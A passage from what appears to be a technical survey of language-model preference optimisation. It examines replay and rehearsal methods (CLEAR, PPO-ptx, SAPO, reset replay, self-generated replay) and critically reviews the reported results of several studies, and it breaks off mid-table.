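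A speech experiment suggests that the value of $\beta$ can matter more than the choice between DPO and WPO. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model with human recordings as the chosen responses and the model's own speech as the rejected ones. They tested DPO, WPO, and two losses that score the chosen and rejected responses separately, APO-zero and NCA. The starting model had a word error rate of 3.9%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rate was 4.6% after DPO and 4.8% after WPO. At $\beta = 0.01$, the rates were 29.8% and 25.6%. With APO-zero and NCA, the rate stayed between 3.6% and 3.8% at both values of $\beta$.

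At $\beta = 0.1$, the recordings became less probable under DPO and WPO and more probable under the other two losses, which seems to favour protecting the chosen response. However, when Vu and colleagues added another speech model and synthetic chosen speech, intelligibility sometimes worsened as the chosen speech became more probable and sometimes improved as it became less probable. They also tested only two values of $\beta$, and the same value doesn't produce equally strong updates under different losses. A fair comparison would tune each loss separately and then judge the text or speech that each policy generates.

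## Replaying supervised examples during preference optimisation

Most of the changes to the loss described so far use only prompts from the preference dataset. Replay also trains the policy on examples from an earlier stage of training, such as the SFT data, alongside the preference pairs. Continuing to train the policy to predict well-written text makes it less likely to lose the ability to write it. Replay needs no new samples or labels, because the developer already has the examples.

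### Rehearsal in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) applied replay to agents trained by reinforcement learning in three-dimensional game environments.

The first experiments tested whether forgetting was the real problem. A network can do badly on an old task because the old and new tasks conflict, or because training on the new task has overwritten what it learned from the old one. When one network trained on three tasks at once, it did at least as well as three separate networks, so the tasks didn't conflict. When training cycled through the tasks one at a time, the score on each task fell as soon as training moved to the next.

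Their method, CLEAR, stores past experience in a buffer and normally draws half of the training data from it. The network learns from this old experience with the usual reinforcement learning losses, corrected for the fact that an older policy chose the actions. A further term, called behavioural cloning, penalises the network for behaving differently from its past self:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

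Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $\mu$ is the policy in use when the buffer stored the experience. The penalty is zero if the two policies match, and it becomes large if the current policy gives almost no probability to an action that was likely under the old one. A similar term preserves the network's estimates of future reward.

The table shows the average reward over the whole of training, so it reflects both how fast the network learned and how much it forgot:

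| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One task at a time, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, half replay | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR, one quarter replay | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR, replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, small buffer | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

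When half of its training data was replayed, CLEAR closed between 75% and 93% of the gap between training on one task at a time and training on all of them at once. The share of replay made little difference unless the network trained only on replayed data. In that case, it was slower to learn a puzzle with keys and doors. It also did worse on a fourth task the later that task was introduced, because the new task then made up a smaller part of the replay buffer.

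The small buffer held 5 million of the 900 million frames in the run. Average scores with it were almost as good, but the network forgot slightly more. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to the few stored examples because it trained on them so often. They also warn that fitting an old policy's behaviour can be harmful if the right behaviour has changed.

### Adding replay to a preference loss

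In preference optimisation, the simplest form of replay adds an SFT loss on stored examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{replay}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the DPO loss or another preference loss, $D_{\text{replay}}$ is the store of earlier examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of replay. Each update then has four steps:

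1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute the preference loss.
2. Draw a batch of stored examples and compute the SFT loss.
3. Multiply the SFT loss by $\lambda$ and add it to the preference loss.
4. Update the policy on the sum.

A developer can also replay examples only at intervals, such as every tenth update. This takes less compute, but the policy can drift further before the next correction.

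The replay objective looks like DPO with an SFT term on the chosen response, but its SFT term uses examples from outside the preference pairs. Replay therefore doesn't directly train the policy to reproduce the faults of a synthetic chosen response. It also doesn't directly stop that response's probability from falling, so both responses in a pair can become less likely while the policy continues to fit the stored examples.

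If SFT ran until the model stopped improving on its training data, replay should have little effect when preference optimisation begins, because the gradients from different SFT examples roughly cancel. The effect should grow as the policy drifts, because the gradients no longer cancel and instead pull the policy back. If SFT stopped earlier, replay partly continues the unfinished training.

Like the SFT term on chosen responses, replay gains relative strength as DPO's gradient shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a replayed example of 100 tokens has less weight than each response in a new pair, but more once that pair's $h$ exceeds about 22.

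Besides the schedule, developers choose the source of the examples, their share of each batch and their weight in the loss. The source matters because replay preserves earlier learning only as far as the examples represent it, a point *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes about rehearsal in general. Replaying English instructions would probably do little for a model's Norwegian, and replaying machine translations would keep teaching it translationese. Replay can also work against the preferences, for example if the preferred answers are short and the SFT examples are long.

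The share of replayed examples and the weight on their loss both affect the balance between old and new learning. Too much replay turns the run into further SFT, while a small store of examples can lead to the overfitting that Rolnick and colleagues suspected. Weights reported alone are hard to compare because their effect also depends on batch sizes and on whether the code adds or averages the losses.

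Two studies replay SFT examples during DPO. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, trained a language model to cite documents in its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPDPO*, trained a speech model to emphasise particular words. The table sets their choices beside those for InstructGPT, which used reinforcement learning:

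| | InstructGPT | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed examples | Pretraining text | 6,330 answers with citations | About 258,000 speech clips |
| Share | 8 texts per sampled response | Not given | 64 clips per 32 pairs |
| Weight | 27.8 on replay | Not given | 1 on replay, 0.1 on DPO |
| Schedule | Every update | Fixed interval, length not given | Every update |

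### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI's version of replay, called PPO-ptx, adds a term for pretraining text to the usual reinforcement learning objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The texts $z$ are random samples from the data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and $\gamma$ is the weight of 27.8 in the table above. The table below shows scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

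| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered most of the lost performance on all five benchmarks. OpenAI had used SQuAD and DROP to choose the replay weight, so the other three are a fairer test. Recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO scored 13.1, and PPO with replay (PPO-ptx) scored 15.2.

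Strengthening the KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for replay. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference model for the penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its default greatly reduced the reward and still didn't restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. A replay weight of 20 or more restored it in the same model. One likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts. Customers' requests may contain little that resembles these benchmarks, while pretraining text covers a much wider range.

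Replay also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 52% of the smallest PPO model's answers both true and informative without replay, but only 29% with it. For the largest model, the figures were 75% and 69%. Internet text contains many misconceptions, so continued training on it may have restored some of them. Replay also didn't prevent forgetting over longer training. When OpenAI trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD began above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

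These results show that replay can preserve abilities that the preference data covers poorly. They don't establish that replay prevents DPO from overfitting, because they concern skills rather than fluency, and the policy learned from its own samples instead of a fixed set of pairs.

### Synthetic pairs for answers with citations

Li and colleagues used replay to protect Llama 2 13B from synthetic preference data. They wanted the model to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite a document for each factual statement. They first taught it the format with two epochs of SFT on 6,330 examples from three existing datasets. They then built preference pairs automatically from questions and instructions in seven other datasets.

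For each prompt, a search system retrieved passages from Wikipedia and the SFT model wrote an answer. A separate critic model judged which passages were relevant and whether they supported each statement. Where a statement's citations were all relevant, the SFT model wrote a good version of that statement and one or two deliberately bad ones. All versions continued from the same preceding text, so each pair of good and bad versions differed in only one statement.

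The bad versions contained four kinds of error. The model could base a statement on irrelevant passages, invent facts, mix up facts from the passages, or leave out key points. To illustrate an omission, its instructions included a good sentence listing peanut butter, jelly and bread as the ingredients of a sandwich, and a bad one without the jelly. The paper's appendix gives the number and average length of each kind of statement:

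| Statement | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 95,623 | 174 |
| Based on irrelevant passages | 69,825 | 148 |
| Invented facts | 31,600 | 110 |
| Mixed-up facts | 42,821 | 212 |
| Key points left out | 21,202 | 94 |

The main text gives the number of pairs as 95,263, which may be the count of good statements with two digits swapped. But the algorithm puts each bad statement in its own pair, which would make about 165,000 pairs. It is therefore unclear how many pairs Li and colleagues used in training.

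The SFT model wrote both statements in each pair, but they aren't on-policy because it wrote the bad versions under instructions to produce low-quality text, which are absent when it answers real questions. The labels were also fixed by design, so DPO has no finite target for $h$. DPO can also use length as a shortcut to separate good statements from bad, since statements with omissions or invented facts were much shorter on average than good ones.

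Li and colleagues applied the DPO loss to individual statements instead of whole answers. A response's log-probability is the sum of its statements' log-probabilities, so $h$ for an answer also splits into one term per statement. They averaged the loss over statements, which lets training target the statement that contains the error. At a fixed interval, they added the SFT loss on the original examples, intending to reduce the overfitting and text degradation that distribution shift in the synthetic data might cause. Neither the paper nor the README for its code gives the length of the interval.

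The trained model cited its sources more accurately on all three test sets. Citation F1 combines two measures: how many statements have adequate support from their citations, and how many citations are actually needed for that support. Correctness uses a different measure for each test set:

| Test set | Correctness after SFT | Correctness after both stages | Citation F1 after SFT | Citation F1 after both stages |
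|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 36.6 | 40.5 | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| StrategyQA | 62.5 | 61.8 | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| ELI5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 18.2 | 25.2 |

However, these gains don't show that replay helped, because Li and colleagues don't report results for the full method without replay. Their ablations on ASQA tested other parts of the method. Citation F1 fell from 71.2 to 67.3 without the pairs containing invented facts and to 70.4 without those containing omissions, but stayed at 71.2 without those containing mixed-up facts. It fell to 67.1 when they applied the preference loss to whole responses, and to 69.4 without the ASQA training questions.

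Comparing losses gives a little indirect evidence about overfitting. IPO, whose target for $h$ is finite, reached a citation F1 of 70.9 on ASQA, almost the same as the statement-level DPO loss. If DPO's infinite target had badly damaged its run, IPO should have scored higher. The damage may have been small even without replay, or replay may have prevented it. Li and colleagues also trained for only one epoch and updated only a small low-rank adapter, both of which could have limited overfitting without replay.

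The closest evidence on text quality is MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human-written text. In a further experiment with three random seeds, Li and colleagues report these results on ASQA:

| Training | Correctness | MAUVE | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.59 | 77.68 | 37.68 |
| Preference optimisation only | 35.10 | 74.68 | 35.92 |
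| SFT, then preference optimisation with replay | 40.43 | 73.24 | 37.10 |

MAUVE fell by 4.4 points between SFT and the end of the full method, even with replay. The reported spread across seeds was 1.7 points for the full method and 0.5 for SFT alone, so the fall is probably more than noise. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell by 0.6 points. Replay may have prevented a larger decline, but the experiment can't confirm this. The model in the second row isn't a clear comparison, because it was trained without the initial SFT stage and the paper doesn't report whether its training included replay.

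The corresponding MAUVE result for ELI5 is probably a misprint. The table shows a large drop, from 34.84 after SFT to 24.91 after the full method, but the model's citation precision in the same row is also 24.91, with the same spread of 0.06. ROUGE-L on ELI5 fell only from 21.19 to 20.79.

In Li and colleagues' study, people reviewed 50 ASQA answers that an automatic checker had flagged for citation errors and sorted the errors by type. About half involved invented facts. The review didn't measure how naturally the answers read, so the study contains no direct test of fluency. Repeating the run with replay switched off, then asking readers to compare the two sets of answers, would test the claim directly.

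### A speech model with and without replay

Chen and colleagues did run DPO without replay, although on speech rather than text. They wanted a speech model to follow markers around the words a user wants to emphasise. For example, emphasising "called" in "She called today" suggests that she called rather than sent a message.

The base model was trained on 300,000 hours of speech in 21 languages. For SFT, an existing emphasis detector scored each word in about 258,000 recordings, and a program put markers around the high-scoring words. After SFT, the model responded only weakly to the markers.

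To build preference pairs, the SFT model generated five readings of each sentence with markers and three without. The detector scored how much the markers strengthened the target words and whether those words stood out from the rest. The best reading became the chosen sample and the worst the rejected one. Filters removed pairs in which either clip was unclear, distorted or too unlike the intended voice, leaving 5,171 pairs.

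The speech model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into speech over several steps. Its probability for a clip is hard to compute, so the preference loss uses the error in the model's denoising predictions instead. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the errors on the chosen and rejected clips, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(E^+_\theta - E^+_{\text{ref}}) - (E^-_\theta - E^-_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

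It has the same weakness as DPO on text. If the error on the chosen clip rises by 0.5 and the error on the rejected clip rises by 2, the difference is −1.5 and the loss falls, although the model has become worse at producing both clips.

This happened when Chen and colleagues trained without replay. After about 2,000 steps, the errors on both clips rose sharply, and the final model could no longer produce intelligible speech. With replay, each update used 32 preference pairs and 64 replayed clips, and training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

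They also compared two sources of replay. One used the recordings from SFT, and the other used the chosen samples from the preference pairs, which makes it similar to adding an SFT term on chosen responses. Emphasis gain is the average rise in the detector's score for the target word:

| Training | Emphasis gain | Character error rate | Loudness | UTMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.069 | 0.7% | −19.7 | 3.58 | 4.42 |
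| 10,000 more SFT steps | 0.069 | 0.5% | −19.7 | 3.56 | 4.41 |
| DPO, replaying chosen samples | 0.136 | 0.6% | −14.0 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| DPO, replaying SFT recordings | 0.136 | 0.8% | −19.6 | 3.55 | 4.34 |

Both versions of replay prevented the collapse and doubled the emphasis gain. But replaying chosen samples made the speech 5.7 decibels louder than after SFT and lowered its score on NISQA, an automatic measure of speech quality, by about 0.7 points. Replaying recordings kept loudness and the NISQA score close to their original levels. Scores on UTMOS, an automatic measure of naturalness, didn't reflect the problem, so conclusions about quality can depend heavily on the measure used.

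Repetition may explain part of this difference, alongside the contents of the replayed clips. At 64 clips per step, training draws 640,000 clips over the run, which is about two and a half passes through the SFT recordings but more than 120 passes through the 5,171 chosen samples. The chosen samples may have taught the model a louder style, or heavy repetition may have exaggerated a slight tendency. Replaying an equally small subset of the SFT recordings would help separate the two explanations.

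Because the emphasis detector had also labelled the training data, its scores could overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore recruited 364 native speakers of six languages to rate speech from the base model, the SFT model and the DPO model that replayed recordings. On a five-point scale, perceived emphasis rose from 3.15 after SFT to 3.56 after DPO. Naturalness was 3.52 after SFT and 3.47 after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. Listeners didn't rate the version that replayed chosen samples.

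The SFT model generated both clips in every pair, and DPO started from that same model, so a mismatch between sources can't explain the collapse. The pairs became off-policy only as training continued. They also resemble the pairs of refusals in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. The filters ensured that both clips were reasonably clear speech, so the preference loss did little to keep the model's speech clear.

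Repetition probably contributed to the collapse, which began after about 12 passes through the data at 32 pairs per step. The full run made about 62 passes. Most DPO runs on text are much shorter and would end before a comparable point. Chen and colleagues don't report whether stopping earlier would have produced strong emphasis without replay.

Removing replay may also have made the preference updates larger. The AdamW optimiser scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, which include those from the SFT loss when replay is used. Without replay, the scale depends on the preference loss alone, so giving that loss a weight of 0.1 no longer makes its updates much smaller. A run without replay at a lower learning rate would show whether the replayed speech was necessary or whether smaller preference updates would have been enough.

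It is unclear how far the result applies to text. A diffusion model's denoising error can grow for every clip at once, but when a language model assigns less probability to the responses in its training pairs, that probability may shift to other readable responses. Both losses have the weakness that replay is meant to correct, but a language model trained for one epoch may not need such a strong correction.

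### Replay in other language-model training

Experiments on other kinds of text training suggest that replay can reduce forgetting, though not reliably. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning changes the examples a model learns from as its policy changes. To study the order of these examples without reinforcement learning, it trained models on them with SFT. Keeping the original order caused forgetting. Adding a weighted loss on earlier examples consistently reduced forgetting and helped the model retain a wider range of solutions. Shuffling all the examples had a similar benefit, so replay may help partly because the model continues to train on older material.

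*CapTrack* (2026) reported less favourable results from comparing training on legal text with and without general replay data, across several models and post-training algorithms. Replay reduced forgetting in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the model, the ability and the algorithm. General data may contain too few examples of a particular skill to protect it, or may train the model towards a style that conflicts with what it already does well.

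Replayed text can match the model more closely if an earlier checkpoint generates it, as in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

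## Replaying preference pairs and self-generated text

Researchers use "replay" for three practices. Rehearsal mixes examples from earlier training into later training, as in the methods above. A replay buffer stores responses from recent versions of the policy, and training draws batches from it. Repeated updating makes several updates on one batch before moving to the next.

Rehearsal is meant to prevent overfitting and forgetting, but repeated updates on the same data can cause both. In the priming experiment described earlier, 200 updates on one small batch did lasting damage to a model's mathematical ability. A buffer can avoid this repetition if each step adds as many pairs as it draws. Training then uses each pair about once on average, but later than it would without the buffer. The main risk is that the pairs become off-policy while they are stored. For example, a buffer of 2,000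 pairs that takes in 50 new ones per step keeps each pair for 40 steps, so its contents are about 20 steps old on average.

### Buffers of preference pairs

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, use a buffer to train without ready-made pairs. Their method, SAPO, needs only prompts with one good response each:

1. Split a good response into a beginning A, a middle B of 256 tokens and an ending C, at a random point.
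2. Give the prompt and A to an averaged copy of the policy, which writes a new middle, B′.
3. Make the original response the chosen one, and A, B′ and C together the rejected one.
4. Add the pair to a queue of 2,000, from which the oldest pairs drop out first.
5. Draw a batch from the queue, favouring pairs that training has used less often, and update the policy with a preference loss.

The averaged copy is meant to make the rejected responses less sensitive to any single update. Its weights follow the policy's according to

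$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an update every two steps, the copy lags the policy by only two or three steps on average. The queue holds about a quarter of an epoch's pairs, so it probably accounts for most of the delay.

No judge checks whether B′ is worse than B. The original is always labelled as preferred, so DPO has no finite target for $h$, and the label becomes less reliable as the policy improves. The ending C was also written to follow B, so the policy may learn to recognise an awkward join between B′ and C instead of a worse answer.

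Yin and colleagues trained on 7,600 conversations for four epochs. They compared SAPO with DPO on the dataset's original pairs and with SPIN, an earlier method that generates all its rejected responses before each round. In the table, the general score averages six benchmarks, and IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit:

| Model and method | General score | IFEval | MT-Bench |
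|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 63.3 | 45.5 | 7.04 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPIN | 64.4 | 45.9 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, SAPO | 65.2 | 48.3 | 7.38 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 63.6 | 35.3 | 7.18 |
| Mistral 7B, SPIN | 64.6 | 38.7 | 7.00 |
| Mistral 7B, SAPO | 64.7 | 44.6 | 7.38 |

Some of SAPO's gain comes from regularly replacing the reference model with the averaged copy. With a fixed reference model, Llama scored 44.3 on IFEval, below ordinary DPO, although its general score was still about a point higher. For Mistral, SAPO also cut the average response length on AlpacaEval 2 from 8,193 characters to 2,789. The starting model may often have failed to stop, so learning to end a response could explain part of Mistral's improvement.

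Yin and colleagues ablated the buffer using ORPO, a loss that combines SFT with a comparison of the two responses' odds and has no reference model. Sampling from the current policy instead reduced Llama's IFEval score from 50.4 to 36.7 and its general score from 67.4 to 66.0, while MT-Bench rose slightly. This ablation removed the queue and the averaged copy together, so it doesn't show whether the queue helped. The buffer didn't remove the need to limit training, because more epochs raised IFEval scores but lowered the general score. Yin and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting.

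A buffer can also store difficult cases instead of old responses. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) train two vision-language models, a critic and a generator, on about 39,000 human-labelled pairs. The critic judges which response is better, the generator reads the critique and makes its own judgement, and the critic then revises its choice. If both final judgements match the human label, the generator writes an improved response. Otherwise, the pair joins a first-in-first-out queue.

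Later batches take about a fifth of their cases from the front of the queue. The models rejudge these cases, and those that fail again go to the back. The queue stores the two responses and the label but not the models' earlier judgements, so the text the models learn from remains on-policy.

Between 21% and 35% of returning cases passed, and the rate rose during training. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time, so the rise is better evidence of learning than the rate. In the 4-billion-parameter version, removing the queue made the critic less accurate and reduced the generator's improvement on open-ended tasks. These models were trained with PPO on human labels, so the result may not carry over to DPO on synthetic pairs. A mislabelled pair is especially likely to keep failing, so a queue of failures could give labelling errors more influence than a single pass would.

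### How reset replay works

Liu and colleagues, who ran the priming experiment, wanted to make several updates on each batch without the damage that they had observed. Their method makes three passes over a batch of prompts by default. Each pass has five steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a fresh pair.
2. For each prompt, the program randomly keeps either this fresh pair or an initial pair. Initial pairs come from the original dataset, and the starting model writes the rejected response if the dataset lacks one.
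3. The program pulls some of the policy's weights halfway back towards their initial values.
4. The policy trains on the selected pairs with a weighted sum of the SFT loss on chosen responses and the DPO loss.
5. The updated policy becomes the reference model for the next pass.

The mix of data and losses changes with each pass. With $L$ passes, the chance of using an initial pair on pass $\ell$ is $1 - \ell/(2L)$, and the SFT loss has a weight of $\ell/(2L)$. For three passes, this gives:

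| Pass | Initial pairs | SFT weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These values follow the paper's pseudocode. In the paper's text, however, the first pass uses only the preference loss, which would fit a count starting from zero. In both versions, early passes rely on known responses, and later passes use more of the policy's own.

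The pull on the weights follows

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. If every pass moved a weight by the same amount $u$, its distance from the starting value would be $u$ after one pass, $1.5u$ after two and $1.75u$ after three, approaching $2u$. This limit matters because the reference model changes after every pass, so the DPO loss penalises only the latest movement. But the program resets only the output projections of the attention layers, and the other weights can keep drifting.

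The mixed loss can be much closer to SFT than its weights suggest. As written, the SFT loss is not divided by response length. With equal weights, DPO's $\beta$ at 0.01 and $h$ at zero, the SFT loss would push up the chosen response's log-probability 200 times as hard as the DPO loss. If the code averages the SFT loss over tokens, the two losses push equally hard for a 200-token solution.

Reset replay reuses prompts but still samples new responses on each pass. Three passes with five samples each require 15 new responses per prompt, and some of the resulting pairs go unused.

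### Results of reset replay

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues tested reset replay against two baselines, training three small models on 8,000 mathematics problems with five preference losses. One baseline made a single pass, and the other sampled fresh pairs for three rounds without resets. Reset replay had the highest average in all 15 combinations of model and loss, leading the three-round baseline by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

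The two tiny competition benchmarks mentioned earlier can distort those averages, so the table covers only the four larger ones, for DPO and SimPO:

| Model and loss | Single pass | Three rounds | Reset replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 34.5 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO | 34.5 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, DPO | 49.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SimPO | 48.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 |
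| Phi-3 mini, DPO | 29.4 | 26.8 | 30.1 |
| Phi-3 mini, SimPO | 28.7 | 25.7 | 30.1 |

Three rounds of training without resets left Qwen and Phi-3 worse than a single pass did, and reset replay avoided that decline. With DPO, though, reset replay improved on a single pass by only 0.6 or 0.7 points for these two models. SimPO benefited more, especially on Llama.

A stronger KL penalty is a simpler way to limit drift. Liu and colleagues conclude that resets work better, but their Qwen results don't clearly support this. On the same four benchmarks, ordinary DPO with $\beta = 1$ averaged 50.3, slightly above reset replay's 50.1. The paper also gives two different six-benchmark averages for reset replay on Qwen, 37.95 in the main comparison and 39.9 beside the KL results. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 1$ scored 39.6, which is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. The Llama results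 support the conclusion more clearly, with reset replay scoring 36.3 on the four larger benchmarks and DPO with $\beta = 1$ scoring 34.2.

Ablations on Llama suggest that moderate resets help a little. Accuracy on GSM8K was 43.0% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 41.7% without resets, and 38.3% when each reset fully restored the chosen weights to their initial values. On MATH, the figures were 37.9%, 36.1% and 35.3%. Applying the reset to every layer reduced GSM8K accuracy to 37.8%, almost the same as before training. Removing the SFT loss lowered the scores by less than a point, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its gains were not significant.

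Even with resets, ten passes per batch reduced performance, though two, three or five worked better than one. Five passes scored slightly higher than three but took 66% more training time.

The method's effect varied with model size. This table averages GSM8K and MATH scores for five Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | DPO | DPO with reset replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 44.9 | 44.3 |
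| 4 billion | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| 14 billion | 48.0 | 60.5 |

Two of the five averages fell, although Liu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across sizes. The large gain at 14 billion parameters is partly due to a poor baseline, since DPO alone had reduced that model's GSM8K score from 64.3 to 51.5.

Some evidence suggests that the method changes the network as intended. After 200 steps with reset replay, the share of neurons with almost constant activity was 17% in Llama and 13% in Qwen, compared with the 59% and 26% mentioned earlier for ordinary DPO. But the total distance from the initial weights was almost identical under both methods, at 0.91 for Llama. Resets repeatedly reduced this distance during training, and later updates restored it.

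According to the paper, the SFT loss keeps the policy from degrading into repetitive or meaningless text. The experiments did not measure this effect, because they scored only answers to mathematics and knowledge questions.

### Replaying the model's own text

Rehearsal normally requires examples from earlier training, which many developers don't have. A language model can generate substitutes because it approximates the distribution of its training text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that such text could replace stored pretraining data with little or no loss of protection against forgetting. They fine-tuned models on new tasks with ordinary next-token prediction, so their results don't directly test preference optimisation.

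They added a weighted replay loss to the new task's loss, as in the replay objective given earlier. The replay loss was either the next-token loss used in SFT or a KL penalty, which compares the full next-token distributions of the original model and the model in training.

If the original model $\pi_0$ wrote the text, the two losses have the same average gradient. For a generated text $z$,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}[\log \pi_0(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$$

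The first term doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, and the second is the next-token loss, so minimising that loss also minimises the KL divergence. This holds only if the samples come unaltered from the original model, because filtering them or sampling at a lower temperature would change their distribution.

The identity fails when another source wrote the text. Next-token training then moves the model towards that source, while the KL penalty still asks it to keep its original predictions after each piece of the text. An invented example with three possible next tokens shows the difference. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while in another corpus they follow the same words 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. At the start of fine-tuning, the replay losses push the three logits as follows:

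| Replay loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, text from either source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token loss, own text, average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token loss, own text, one sample of A | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Next-token loss, other corpus, average | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

The KL penalty has no effect until the model begins to drift, whereas next-token training on another corpus changes the model immediately, even if the new task hasn't caused any forgetting. When that corpus is self-generated text, each sample still pushes the model away from its starting point, and these pushes cancel only on average. Marek and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's remaining advantage over training on self-generated text to this noise, which is greater with small batches.

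Their largest experiment taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document. The model produced passages that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. They compared this text with the public corpus for OLMo 3, another language model, because Llama's pretraining data is not public.

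Fine-tuning without replay reduced accuracy on three knowledge and science benchmarks. The KL penalty almost eliminated this forgetting with either source of text. Next-token training on the OLMo 3 corpus caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn the new corpus as well as Verilog, which fits the example above. So a general corpus may be a poor choice for ordinary replay if its style differs from the model's, but it can still supply text for a KL penalty.

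This penalty uses samples from the original model, whereas the KL term in RLHF uses samples from the current policy. If the policy stops producing some kind of text, the original model's samples still include it, so the penalty can detect the change. A developer could add such a penalty to DPO. The base-anchored method described earlier does something similar with the reference model's answers to training prompts. Text generated without a prompt covers more subjects but may contain few conversations, so it might preserve knowledge better than conversational style.

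Replay also can't create spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. It couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the KL penalty. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps. Replay allowed faster training with little forgetting. Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, so the limits could be quite different for the models developers usually train with DPO.

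### Combining stored and self-generated examples

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used both kinds of replay at a much larger scale. Jupiter-N is adapted from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. One epoch of SFT, again without preference optimisation, added Welsh, knowledge of British culture and skill at operating a computer terminal.

The replay data included 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original instruction training and about 10,000 responses that the unmodified model had generated. Some of these responses included reasoning, to preserve the model's ability to answer both with and without it. Replay made up about 22% of the training examples but only 10% of the tokens before any truncation, because the terminal examples were very long.

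Jupiter-N kept its mathematics score, with 94.0% on GSM8K compared with 93.6% for Nemotron. Instruction following stayed level or improved. There was no comparison run without replay at this size, so these results can't show how much replay contributed. Drayson did compare mixtures on a model with 4 billion parameters:

| 4-billion-parameter model | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
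|---|---|---|
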